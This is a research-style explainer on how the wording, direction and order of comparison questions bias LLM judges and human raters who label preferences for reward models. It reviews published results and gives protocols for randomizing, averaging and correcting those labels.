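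Some contradictions occur because the model misreports its result. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) describes models that are asked how A relates to B, work out how B relates to A, and fail to reverse the result. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar error in 69% of GPT-4o-mini's contradictory pairs. The model reasoned the same way for both questions but failed to reverse its final yes or no. A judge that makes this error may compare two answers correctly and still produce the wrong label.

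### Replacing "better" with "worse"

Liu, Guo and colleagues also asked the models which of two summaries had better coherence, then which had worse coherence, keeping both summaries in the same positions. Both questions are undirected, so the test isolates the effect of the comparative word. The table gives results for five of the ten models, next to the results of an ordinary swap test.

| Model | Compatible verdicts after swapping the summaries | Compatible verdicts after replacing "better" with "worse" |
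|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 Chat | 73% | 85% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 49% |

Llama 3 8B did fairly well in the swap test, but its answers to the "better" and "worse" questions agreed no more often than chance. Llama 2 13B showed the opposite pattern. A developer therefore can't use a swap test to predict how a judge will respond to new wording.

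Comparing the two columns also helps to identify the kind of position effect. Some judges may pick the first answer whichever question is asked, and so name the same answer as both better and worse. Others may find the first answer better, and so name the second as worse. Position decided 41% of Llama 2 13B's pairs, but only 16% of its verdicts changed when "worse" replaced "better", so most of its position effect must have been of the second kind.

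In Brucks and Toubia (2025), *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, GPT-4 saw three sets of items and said which of the last two was closer to the first set, or which was farther from it. It chose the option listed first 70.4% of the time with "closer" and 56.4% with "farther". This suggests that GPT-4 tended both to pick the first option and to see it as closer. If the two tendencies simply add up, the first raised the rate about 13 points above chance, and the second added 7 points with "closer" and subtracted 7 with "farther". The first set was the referent in both questions, so the experiment didn't test the direction of comparison.

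Liu, Guo and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step did not reliably make their answers more consistent. Agreement between answers to the "better" and "worse" versions of the question rose from 49% to 61% for Llama 3 8B but fell from 84% to 40% for Llama 2 13B. The researchers suggest that a model may apply different standards each time it reasons.

Negative questions may be harder for models partly because of patterns in their training data. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey suggests that models associate higher scores with better quality, which causes problems when they rate faults. One item's average sexism rating was 1.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, but 3.17 on an equivalent letter scale.

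All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and position effects have since shrunk considerably in ordinary chat models. Sensitivity to wording may have shrunk too, but it has not disappeared. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) checked whether models' choices between items and prices fitted a single set of dollar values. It found large inconsistencies that depended on the model and on how the researchers asked.

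### The pull of "more" and "less"

A comparative word in the question can also bias the answer towards that word. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested this in *More or Less Wrong* with 300 arithmetic problems about two people, such as how long each spends cleaning in a week. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's.

Each problem came in 14 versions, made by placing each of seven wordings once at the beginning of the prompt and once at the end. One wording was neutral. The other six used "more", "less" or "equal", either in a direct question ("Did Person A spend more…") or in a suggestive statement ("Person A often spends more…").

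The table gives results for two of the six models when the wording came at the beginning and the model replied with one word. Each figure shows how often the model gave an answer on problems where that answer was wrong.

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini, wrong "more" | GPT-4o-mini, wrong "less" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrong "more" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrong "less" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63% | 35% | 26% | 16% |
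| Direct question with "more" | 74% | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| Direct question with "less" | 6% | 92% | 24% | 34% |

GPT-4o-mini followed the question's wording almost completely when the question used "less". Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead gave more wrong "less" answers whether the question used "more" or "less", and neither word increased its wrong "more" answers.

The design also confounds the comparative word with the subject. The correct label describes Person B relative to Person A, but the paper's example cues are about Person A. A model that replies "less" after such a cue may be making a true statement about A. When models explained their reasoning, Shafiei and colleagues found cases where the model worked out that B had spent more but then wrote that A had spent less, which counted as an error. In effect, it had swapped subject and referent to keep the word from the prompt.

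The same mix-up could explain a result for Sonnet that the paper calls surprising. After the suggestion that Person A often spends less, Sonnet's wrong "more" answers rose to 51%. If A spends less, then B spends more, so Sonnet may have followed the meaning of the cue rather than its wording.

Free-form reasoning reduced most of these error rates to below 30% across the six models. Reasoning might help less when choosing between two essays, because there is no arithmetic to check.

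### Yes-or-no questions about a single answer

The clearest evidence on yes-or-no questions comes from judgments that involve no comparison. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 14 judges a question and its negation, such as "is the following TEXT toxic?" and "is the following TEXT non-toxic?" The tasks covered truthfulness, toxicity, grammar and whether a chatbot's response gave usable help towards a prohibited goal. A judge contradicts itself if it answers yes to both questions or no to both.

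GPT-5-mini contradicted itself least often, on 5.7% of items, and Llama 3.2 1B most often, on 66%. When GPT-5-mini answered identical questions three times, its verdicts disagreed only 0.8% of the time, so randomness explains few of its contradictions.

The four OpenAI models leaned slightly towards no, with yes making up 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points less than half of their answers. The Llama models leaned towards yes by 0.2 to 2.4 points. Qwen 2.5 3B leaned towards no by 18 points.

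A judge can have a small average lean and still be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on most items, but its yes-yes and no-no pairs almost cancelled out, so its share of yes answers was within 0.2 points of half. The lean also varied by task. After allowing for each model's overall lean, judges tended towards yes on grammar and toxicity and towards no on truthfulness and prohibited help.

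Hwang and colleagues also found that GPT-5 could produce justifications for contradictory judgements. It judged that one response gave concrete help towards a prohibited goal because the response listed specific design elements for a violent video game. When the question was negated, it judged that the same response avoided concrete help because the response was only a general description.

These questions have no referent, so they can't show a direction effect. They do show that a developer who asks "Is A better than B?" and accepts yes or no should expect some errors from the answer format alone.

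### Prompts that separate the causes

An AI judge may answer yes to both "Is A better than B?" and "Is B better than A?" for several reasons. It may favour the answer that is the subject of the question or the one named first, or it may tend to say yes. The word "better" may draw its attention to good features. If the developer also swapped the answers on the page, their position is another possible cause.

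Asking the question in four ways while keeping the answers in the same positions separates most of these causes. A yes to the first or fourth question below is a vote for A, and a yes to the second or third is a vote for B.

| Question | Log-odds that A wins |
|---|---|
| Is A better than B? | q + δ + η + ω |
| Is B better than A? | q − δ − η + ω |
| Is A worse than B? | q + δ − η − ω |
| Is B worse than A? | q − δ + η − ω |

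As before, q is the difference in quality between A and B, and δ is the direction effect. The other two terms are new:

- **η** (eta) is the tendency to say yes.
- **ω** (omega) is the effect of the comparative word on this pair. It is positive if "better" favours A more than "worse" does, for example because A has more good features than B and also more bad ones.

Running the four questions with both layouts and averaging the log-odds removes any position effect.

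The first two questions can't separate direction from a tendency to say yes, because δ and η always appear there with the same sign. The third and fourth can, because saying yes to "worse" counts against the subject. Suppose the judge says yes to the four questions 73%, 65%, 50% and 60% of the time. The log-odds for A are then about 1.0, −0.6, 0 and 0.4, which gives:

- δ = (1.0 + 0.6 + 0 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.3
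- η = (1.0 + 0.6 − 0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.5
- ω = (1.0 − 0.6 − 0 − 0.4) / 4 = 0
- q = (1.0 − 0.6 + 0 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.2

A researcher who had asked only the first two questions could have mistaken the whole 0.8 for a direction effect.

A few additions deal with the remaining ambiguities:

1. Ask each question again in the form "Compared with B, is A better?" to separate direction from word order.
2. Ask each question again, but have the judge reply with the name of the better answer. If η disappears, the judge was favouring the word "yes". If it remains, the judge is probably going along with whatever the question suggests.
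3. Add "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?" They give an undirected baseline, and show whether the judge picks the first answer regardless of the question or actually rates it higher.

Using both layouts brings the total to 36 prompts per pair. As in a test on people, the answers need neutral names, assigned at random. The log-odds can come from the probabilities the model gives each reply or from repeated runs.

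A judge that rates the two answers as equally good should answer no to all four questions, which would look like a tendency to say no. The prompt can require the judge to choose, or the researcher can record ties separately. Asking whether an answer is "worse" is also safer than asking whether it is "not better". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that questions beginning "Is it not…" can encourage a model to agree, and uses "Is it false that…" as a more neutral negation.

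Existing tests of rewording can miss the effect of direction. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges respond to different prompts, has five versions of its preference question. They ask which response is "better", "of higher quality" or "stronger", and none makes one response the subject of the comparison. A judge could give the same verdict on all five and still be sensitive to which response is the subject.

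### Whether feature matching applies to language models

Feature matching is so far only an analogy for what happens inside a language model. It is useful for designing experiments, but no study has shown that a model gives extra weight to the subject's unique features.

An asymmetry would not be enough to show that a model gives the subject and the referent different weights. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026), a mathematical framework for comparing documents, produces asymmetric similarity without different weights, because exchanging the documents changes what content is left to compare. A language model could also learn an asymmetry from human writing. Most of the students in Tversky and Gati's study preferred sentences that made the more famous country the referent. If published text has the same habit, a model might rate "North Korea is similar to China" higher than the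 reverse because that kind of sentence is more familiar.

Some models seem to barely compare the items. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. For the smallest models, a formula based on order of mention, popularity and word associations predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Order was the strongest of these cues. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favored. The largest models, with 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own figures when those figures were accurate, and step-by-step reasoning made models of all sizes rely more on their figures.

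In most chat models, the internal representation of each word depends only on the text before it, so the model can use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. This partly resembles a person who reads two items in turn and notices what is new in the second. If the question comes after both answers, its wording can't change how the model has represented them, only how it uses those representations to judge them. A direction effect might therefore be larger when the question comes first, which a developer could easily test.

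A more direct test would remove one feature at a time. For example, an experimenter could cut the sentence about altitude from the long egg answer and measure how far the log-odds move when that answer is the subject and when it is the referent. Feature matching and sensation weighting both predict a larger movement when it is the subject. Their predictions differ if the experimenter removes an equally good shared feature from both answers. Feature matching then predicts no change in the verdict, while sensation weighting predicts a slight shift against the subject. If each removal has the same effect in both directions, but reversing the question still changes the verdict, a constant advantage for the subject or a tendency to say yes would be a better explanation.

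## Protocols for keeping direction effects out of reward-model labels

The easiest way to protect against direction effects is to ask an undirected question and randomize whatever the question leaves open. Later corrections take more work, and most require a record of how the comparison was presented to each rater or AI judge. Nearly all the measured results for these remedies are for position effects, so their benefit against direction effects is partly inferred.

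Small errors deserve attention because training the policy can magnify them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a formula for this. If a reward model overrates one answer relative to another by Δr, then at the ideal end point of training, the policy's odds of writing the first answer instead of the second are too high by a factor of

exp(Δr / c)

where c is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With δ = 0.5, a 60:40 imbalance in which model is the subject produces a false gap of about 0.10. If c is 0.05, that gap multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The change in practice also depends on the model's capacity and the training method.

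### Wording the question

A developer can ask "Which answer is better?" and give the answers neutral names. The form can record the strength of a preference on a line with one name at each end and "about the same" in the middle. The software should randomize which name goes on the left.

This takes almost no extra work in a new project. A project that already has labels from a directed scale loses some comparability between old and new labels when it switches, so it should first collect a few hundred labels in both formats.

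The best evidence for symmetric formats is that the subject's extra weight disappeared when Englund and Hellström replaced worded statements with arrows. But their students judged things like apples and headaches, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with chatbot answers.

Wänke argues that researchers can approximate a fully undirected question but not achieve one. A request to compare BMW and Mercedes with each other still names BMW first, and people may start from it. The answer format can also reintroduce direction. Someone who knows the sizes of Frankfurt and Heidelberg could correctly report that Frankfurt is larger or that Heidelberg is smaller, but a form usually allows only one of these answers. An undirected question therefore removes the influence of the wording but leaves the rater's own habits, which is a reason to randomize as well.

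### Randomizing and recording

The software should randomize which answer comes first in every comparison, even when the question is undirected. If an instruction or answer option makes one answer the subject, the software should randomize the subject separately, so that all four combinations of subject and position occur. It should save the following with every label:

- the two answers and the model that wrote each one
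- which answer came first, and which was the subject
- the exact wording and the order of the answer options
- the rater, and how many comparisons that rater had already made in the session

The main cost is an interface that can show all the versions. The extra columns are cheap, and no one can reconstruct them later.

Tossing a coin to choose the subject of each comparison works well in large datasets but can leave small groups unbalanced. With 100 comparisons between two models, a split of 60:40 or worse occurs about 6% of the time, but with 20 comparisons it occurs about half the time. The software can avoid this by making each model the subject in exactly half of their comparisons and randomizing which half.

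Randomization doesn't remove the effect from individual labels, but it mostly turns a systematic advantage for one source into noise.

### Shorter sessions and written reasons

The main evidence for shorter sessions is Wänke's experiment with felt-tip pens, where the direction effect was larger near the end of a 20-minute questionnaire. The experiment compared only two points in the questionnaire, so it doesn't show that 20 minutes is a safe limit. A developer could start with short sessions, record each label's place in the session and check whether the direction effect grows as the session goes on.

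Shorter sessions increase the share of time spent on overhead. If logging in and rereading the guidelines takes three minutes, that is 5% of a session with an hour of work but 13% of one with 20 minutes of work. Shuffling the tasks adds no overhead and keeps one model's answers from always coming late in the session, when the wording affects labels most.

Raters can write down one strength and one weakness of each answer before giving a verdict, starting with a randomly chosen answer. This takes more of their time, but Hodges's studies suggest that it could make them weigh the two answers more evenly. Asking them why one answer is better than the other would be less useful, because that question itself sets a direction of comparison.

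Asking AI judges to explain their reasoning before choosing an answer doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested four GPT models on pairs in which the worse answer looked good but didn't follow the user's instructions. All four were less accurate when they explained both answers' strengths and weaknesses first. GPT-4o-mini, for example, fell from 68% to 63%. The researchers then read 100 explanations that had led to wrong verdicts and found that 64 had correctly described the worse answer's faults.

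### Rating answers separately

If raters score one answer at a time, neither answer is the subject or referent of a comparison. The developer compares the two scores afterwards. Scoring four answers to the same prompt takes four ratings, while comparing every pair takes six judgments, or twelve if an AI judge sees each pair in both orders.

The two answers should not appear one after the other, since a rater may still use the first as a standard for the second. In Englund and Hellström's booklets, at least two full pages separated the ratings of items from the same pair.

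Jeong and colleagues compared separate and pairwise judging on the misleading pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. They also tested PRePair, a hybrid in which the judge analyses each answer in a separate prompt and then compares the two answers with both analyses in view. The table shows agreement with human preferences.

| Judge | Misleading pairs: separate | Pairwise | PRePair | Ordinary pairs: separate | Pairwise | PRePair |
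|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Separate rating was better than pairwise comparison on the misleading pairs but worse on the ordinary ones. PRePair, which analyzes each answer separately before comparing them, kept most of both advantages. It needs an extra prompt for each answer, although a developer can reuse the analysis when the same answer appears in another pair. Position and direction can still affect the result because the final step is a comparison.

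Part of the poor result on ordinary pairs may come from coarse scores. MT-Bench allows ties, and a judge that gives both answers the same score produces one. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) found that models bunch their scores around a few numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama 3.3 70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Pairwise comparison worked better than these raw scores, but averaging all nine possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, worked better still. A developer who has AI judges rate answers separately should therefore use this weighted average instead of the raw score.

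Order can affect ratings even when each text is rated separately. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, 2026) asked six judges to score a single text by choosing from a list of five described scores, and varied the order of the list. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B chose the first 28% of the time. Without an order effect, both figures would be 20%. Across the judges, reordering the list changed which answer ranked highest on 15% to 41% of prompts.

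Rating answers separately also does little to help a judge that doesn't recognize the better one. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on mathematical proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B picked the correct proof 95% of the time when it came first and 10% when it came second. It was right in both orders on 9.4% of pairs. Rating each proof separately removed the position effect but raised its score only to 13.7%.

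The benefit of separate rating is less certain for human raters. Jeong and colleagues tested only AI judges, and Licht and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's comparisons measured political texts more reliably than their direct ratings did. Separate rating might remove the direction effect but add enough noise to make the labels worse overall.

### Asking an AI judge more than once

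If the question is undirected, the developer asks the judge about each pair in both orders. If the prompt must be directed, each order needs both wordings, which makes four prompts per pair. The judge should reply with the name of the better answer, not with yes or no.

For 100,000 pairs, this means 200,000 or 400,000 prompts. The extra prompts aren't always worthwhile, because swapping the answers changed few verdicts of the recent chat models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. A developer using one of these models could ask about a sample of pairs in both orders and about each remaining pair in one random order. A directed prompt would need its own check.

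Suppose a judge gives answer A a 0.70 chance of being better when A comes first and 0.45 when A comes second. Many judges report the second result as a 0.55 chance for B, so the developer has to subtract it from 1 before combining the two. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, do exactly this:

probability for A = ½ × [0.70 + (1 − 0.55)] = 0.575

The next table shows what different rules would do with this pair. The last column gives the score gap at which a scalar reward model would fit the label perfectly.

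| Rule | Label for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the order with A first | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Use only the order with A second | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Average the two probabilities | 0.575 | 0.30 |
| Average the two log-odds | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Average the probabilities, then record only the winner | 1 | As large as possible |
| Record a tie if the two verdicts disagree | 0.5 | 0 |
| Drop the pair if the two verdicts disagree | None | None |

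To train on a label of 0.575, the developer replaces the usual loss with a weighted one:

−0.575 × log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.425 × log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss for this pair is lowest when the reward model gives A a 57.5% chance of winning. A label of 1 for the same pair would push the scores apart as if A were certain to win, although other pairs limit how far they move.

Averaging the log-odds is better in theory, because a constant order effect then cancels exactly. It makes little difference here but can matter for a strongly biased judge. If the two probabilities were 0.95 and 0.20, their average would still be 0.575, but averaging the log-odds would give 0.69. But one overconfident reply can dominate the log-odds average. A probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, which would outweigh almost any reply in the other order. Averaging the probabilities is therefore safer unless the developer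 has checked that the judge's probabilities match how often it is right.

Qian and colleagues point out that recording only the winner can sometimes work better than keeping the probabilities. If a judge's probabilities contradict each other across many pairs, their exact values may be mostly noise, and the winners may be more reliable. A developer can test which works better by comparing both kinds of label with a sample of human judgments.

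### Pairs on which the verdicts disagree

Dropping pairs on which the judge's preference changes with the order of the answers is simple and needs no probabilities. Xu, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs on which their judge, Rubric-ARM, prefers the same answer in both orders. They use these pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The resulting policies scored well, but the experiments didn't compare them with policies trained on all the pairs.

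Dropping pairs with inconsistent verdicts is a problem because position mainly changes verdicts on close pairs. In the worked example, the score gap is 0.32 and the order effect is half the difference between the two log-odds, or 0.52. If a judge with this order effect always picks the answer it considers more likely to be better, it will contradict itself on every pair with a score gap smaller than 0.52, where the better answer should win less than 63% of the time.

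If the gaps in a dataset followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, dropping the contradictions would remove 40% of the pairs and raise the average size of the gap from 0.80 to 1.16. The reward model would get almost no direct evidence about which answers are nearly equal. The mix of subjects could also shift, since essays and advice probably produce more close pairs than arithmetic does.

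If the judge instead samples its verdicts according to its probabilities, the result is different:

1. It picks A in both orders with probability 0.70 × 0.45 = 0.315.
2. It picks B in both orders with probability 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165.
3. It contradicts itself the other 52% of the time, and the developer drops the pair.

A wins 66% of the surviving labels (0.315 / 0.48), which gives log-odds of 0.65, twice the true gap of 0.32. For every pair, a constant order effect cancels out but the gap doubles. If all the labels come from one judge, the doubling only changes the scale of the rewards. But if the developer mixes the filtered labels with labels collected in a single order, the filtered ones will look more decisive than they should.

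Recording contradictions as ties keeps the close pairs. If verdicts are sampled, the average label is 0.315 + (0.5 × 0.52) = 0.575, the same as averaging the probabilities. If the judge always gives its more likely answer, every contradictory pair gets 0.5, so the labels lose the small preference for A.

A consistent judge can also be wrong. In *FormalRewardBench*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave consistent verdicts across the two orders on 98.4% of pairs but never picked the correct proof in both. Dropping pairs with contradictory verdicts would leave almost all its errors in the data. If every verdict named one of the two proofs, the same filter would remove about 86% of pairs for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and a third of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

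A developer who has the judge's probabilities should usually keep every pair and average its probabilities across the two directions. Pairs with large contradictions are also good candidates for human review.

### Corrections during training

Adding flipped copies of the training examples can help a pairwise judge because each copy is a new input to it. If the judge's prompt is directed, the copies should include both wordings and both orders.

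Flipped copies don't help a scalar reward model, because adding one for every pair is equivalent to going through the data twice. The standard loss, which Licht and colleagues also use for their scoring models, depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping the order doesn't change which answer was chosen, so the copy changes the model in exactly the same way as the original. A new label collected in the reverse order is useful because it can disagree with the original.

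Training a pairwise judge on each pair in both orders doesn't correct a label biased by the direction of comparison. If the annotators chose A only because A was the subject of the comparison, the judge learns to prefer A in both orders.

A fitted order parameter can correct the labels, provided the developer recorded the subject. The loss becomes

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected + δx + λz)

where x is 1 if the chosen answer was the subject and −1 if it was the referent, and z does the same for the first and second positions. Training estimates δ and λ along with the scores. The developer then discards them and uses the scores alone.

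Suppose two answers have equal scores and δ is 0.5. With the usual loss, each label produces a gradient of size 0.5 that pushes the scores apart. With the extra term, the gradient's size is 0.38 when the subject wins and 0.62 when the referent wins. If the subject wins 62% of the labels, the gradients cancel and the scores stay equal.

The extra terms add almost no computation. They fail if one model was always the subject, and a single δ can miss an effect that helps good answers and hurts bad ones. Different judges also need different parameters. *BayesJudge* estimates position terms of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative value favours the second answer. If these are log-odds, Haiku would choose the first of two equally good summaries only 9% of the time. Averaging its probabilities over both orders would then shrink small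 gaps between summaries to about a third of their true size, so a fitted term would be better. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the shrinkage would be less than 1%.

Developers can also train a judge to be consistent across both orders. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) put both orders of each pair in the same training batch and rewarded the judge only if it chose the better answer both times. They used 22,000 pairs in which one answer was deliberately made worse, for example by having a model answer an altered version of the question. The table shows how often the judge was right in both orders on two benchmarks. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs by a different method.

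| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B before training | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 56.6% | 65.4% |
| J1 70B | 60.0% | 69.3% |

These gains reflect both better judgment and better consistency, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward. *ConsistRM* (2026) gives a closer comparison. It also scores a pair as correct only if the judge gets it right in both orders. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this score by 1.4 points, while a version that rewards consistency raised it by 5.3.

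The reward should require the judge's answer to be correct as well as the same in both directions of comparison. If it required only consistency, a judge could earn it by always choosing the longer response. However, if the correct answers come from human labels with a direction effect, the judge will learn that effect.

Shuffling the answers during training is simpler. It may explain Rubric-ARM's stability, although no experiment tested training without it. When Xu, Liu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to train a policy by online reinforcement learning, they compared each new answer with a reference answer in both orders. An answer earned a reward of 1 for winning both comparisons, ½ for winning one and 0 for winning neither. With six new answers per prompt, this takes twelve judgments.

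If the judge's prompt is directed, the stability it learns may not carry over to a new wording.

### When debiasing improves agreement with people

Removing an order effect doesn't always bring a judge closer to human opinion. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) had five models compare student essays in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. They trained a scoring model on 5,000 pairs for each essay question, then measured its agreement with human scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show how much the correction changed that agreement.

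| Judge | Verdicts that changed after a swap (ASAP, TOEFL11) | Change in agreement, ASAP | Change in agreement, TOEFL11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 42.8%, 51.4% | +0.006 | +0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.8%, 39.0% | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6%, 23.8% | +0.009 | +0.005 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.8%, 10.5% | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4%, 17.0% | +0.004 | −0.003 |

The two least consistent judges gained most on TOEFL11, a set of essays by people learning English. The correction made almost no difference for the two GPT-4o models, and three of the four changes were slightly negative.

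The gains were small partly because Shibata and Miyamura chose the order of each pair at random, so position probably favoured no group of essays even before the correction. The correction also doubled the number of prompts, and the same budget could have paid for 5,000 more pairs per question. In their experiments with GPT-4o, accuracy improved with more comparisons. When order is already random, adding a new pair may therefore help more than comparing the same pair again.

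Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues compared three ways of ordering the list of scores, with each judge scoring every text ten times under each. The list either stayed in the same order, appeared in ten random orders, or appeared in ten balanced orders that put every score in every position equally often. Scores averaged over the balanced orders agreed with people's ratings significantly better than scores from the fixed list in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges. GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings of summaries rose by 0.083, while that of the much less biased GPT-OSS-120B rose by 0.018.

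Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, and for the judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit of ten. Some of that benefit may come from varying the prompt, because a judge at temperature zero would give nearly the same score every time it saw the fixed list. The experiment is only indirect evidence about preference labels because it reordered the scores rather than two answers.

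Agreement with human labels is a fair test of a judge only if those labels are free of direction effects. In both studies, people had rated each text separately. If a developer instead compares a judge with annotators who used a one-way scale, removing the judge's direction effect could reduce agreement while improving the judge's labels.

### The dispute over averaging

Englund and Hellström recommend collecting preferences in both orders and averaging them. If the items are easy to remember, they advise giving each order to a different group, because people asked twice may repeat their first response to appear consistent. They consider using both orders most important for things that people strongly like or dislike, where their model predicts the largest effects.

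Wänke objects that averaging the results from different wordings can produce a tie that nobody expressed. In the tennis study, each version of the question produced a clear favourite, but Wänke says the average would show no difference between the sports. The published percentages actually average to 56% for tennis and 40% for soccer, although with 30 students that gap could easily be chance. The objection still holds, because neither wording produced a near-even split.

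Wänke thinks undirected questions don't solve this problem and may make it worse. If respondents choose the subject of the comparison themselves, the results still mix both directions, but the researcher no longer knows the proportions.

Wänke recommends choosing the direction of a comparison to suit the question's purpose. A company that plans to replace a product should ask whether the new version is better or worse than the current one, because customers won't make the reverse comparison once the old product is gone. A survey about social change should ask people to compare the present with the past, because something in the present usually prompts that comparison. On this view, reversing the comparison gives people a different task, so the difference between the results shouldn't be treated as error and averaged away.

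Suppose a developer compares a new chatbot with an old one. Raters choose the new one 60% of the time when it is the subject of the comparison and 48% of the time when the old one is. Averaging the two rates gives 54%, a slight preference for the new chatbot. Wänke's approach gives 60%, the rate with the new chatbot as the subject, because the developer is deciding whether to replace the old one.

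For a reward model, averaging is the better choice because the model has to give each answer one score for use in every later comparison, and an answer the policy writes during training is neither the new product nor the old one. The 60% figure corresponds to a score gap of 0.41, of which about 0.16 is the preference that remains after balancing the directions and about 0.24 comes from being the subject of the comparison. Training on that figure would reward the policy for sounding like the new model, mostly because of how the developer worded the question.

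Wänke's argument is stronger for the decision to release the new model, but a fixed direction can bias that decision too. If each new model is the subject and has the same advantage of 0.24, it will win 56% of comparisons even if nothing has improved. After four such releases, the gaps would add up to 0.97, which would suggest that the latest model beats the original 73% of the time. Chatbot users also often see only one answer, so they may not make the comparison in either direction.

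Given the objection about false ties, developers should keep the result for each direction as well as the mean. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.9 and 0.1, but in the second case the wording decided the outcome. Wänke likewise accepts reversing the question in a pretest to find out whether direction matters.

### A protocol for human labels

The second column shows whether researchers have tested the step on preferences between AI answers or whether it is an inference from other evidence.

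| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Ask "Which answer is better?", use neutral names and put one name at each end of the scale. | Inferred from preferences between everyday items |
| 2. Randomize which answer comes first, with equal numbers for each pair of models. | Inferred from statistical theory |
| 3. If the wording has to be directed, randomize the subject separately. | Inferred from surveys and statistical theory |
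| 4. Record the position, subject, wording, rater and place in the session. | Inferred from the data that the later corrections need |
| 5. Ask for a strength and a weakness of each answer before the verdict. | Inferred from ratings of student candidates and college courses |
| 6. Keep sessions short and shuffle the tasks. | Inferred from comparisons of felt-tip pens |
| 7. Before full collection, run a pilot that reverses the subject while keeping the answers in place. | Inferred from survey practice |
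| 8. If the pilot finds an effect, reword the question or fit an order parameter. | Inferred from position effects in AI judges |

If money is short, steps 1, 2 and 4 should come first. They cost little, and step 4 makes it possible to correct the labels later.

### A protocol for AI labels

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Test the judge on close pairs by swapping the answers, repeating the same prompt and reversing the wording. | Swapping and repeating: tested on preference data. Reversing the wording: inferred from factual questions |
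| 2. Use an undirected prompt that asks for the name of the better answer. | Inferred from yes-or-no questions about single texts |
| 3. Ask in both orders, or in one random order if the test found little effect. | Tested for position on student essays, with gains mainly for inconsistent judges |
| 4. If the prompt has to be directed, use both wordings in both orders. | Inferred from statistical theory |
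| 5. Average the probabilities and keep the pairs that disagree. | Inferred from the effect of dropping close pairs |
| 6. For a strongly biased judge, fit an order parameter. | Tested for position on AI judgments of preference data |
| 7. When training a judge, include both orders and reward it only for being right in both. | Tested for position on preference data |
| 8. Compare a sample of the labels with separate ratings by people. | Inferred from essay scoring and rubric judging |

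The developer should repeat step 1 after any change to the judge, the prompt or the type of task.
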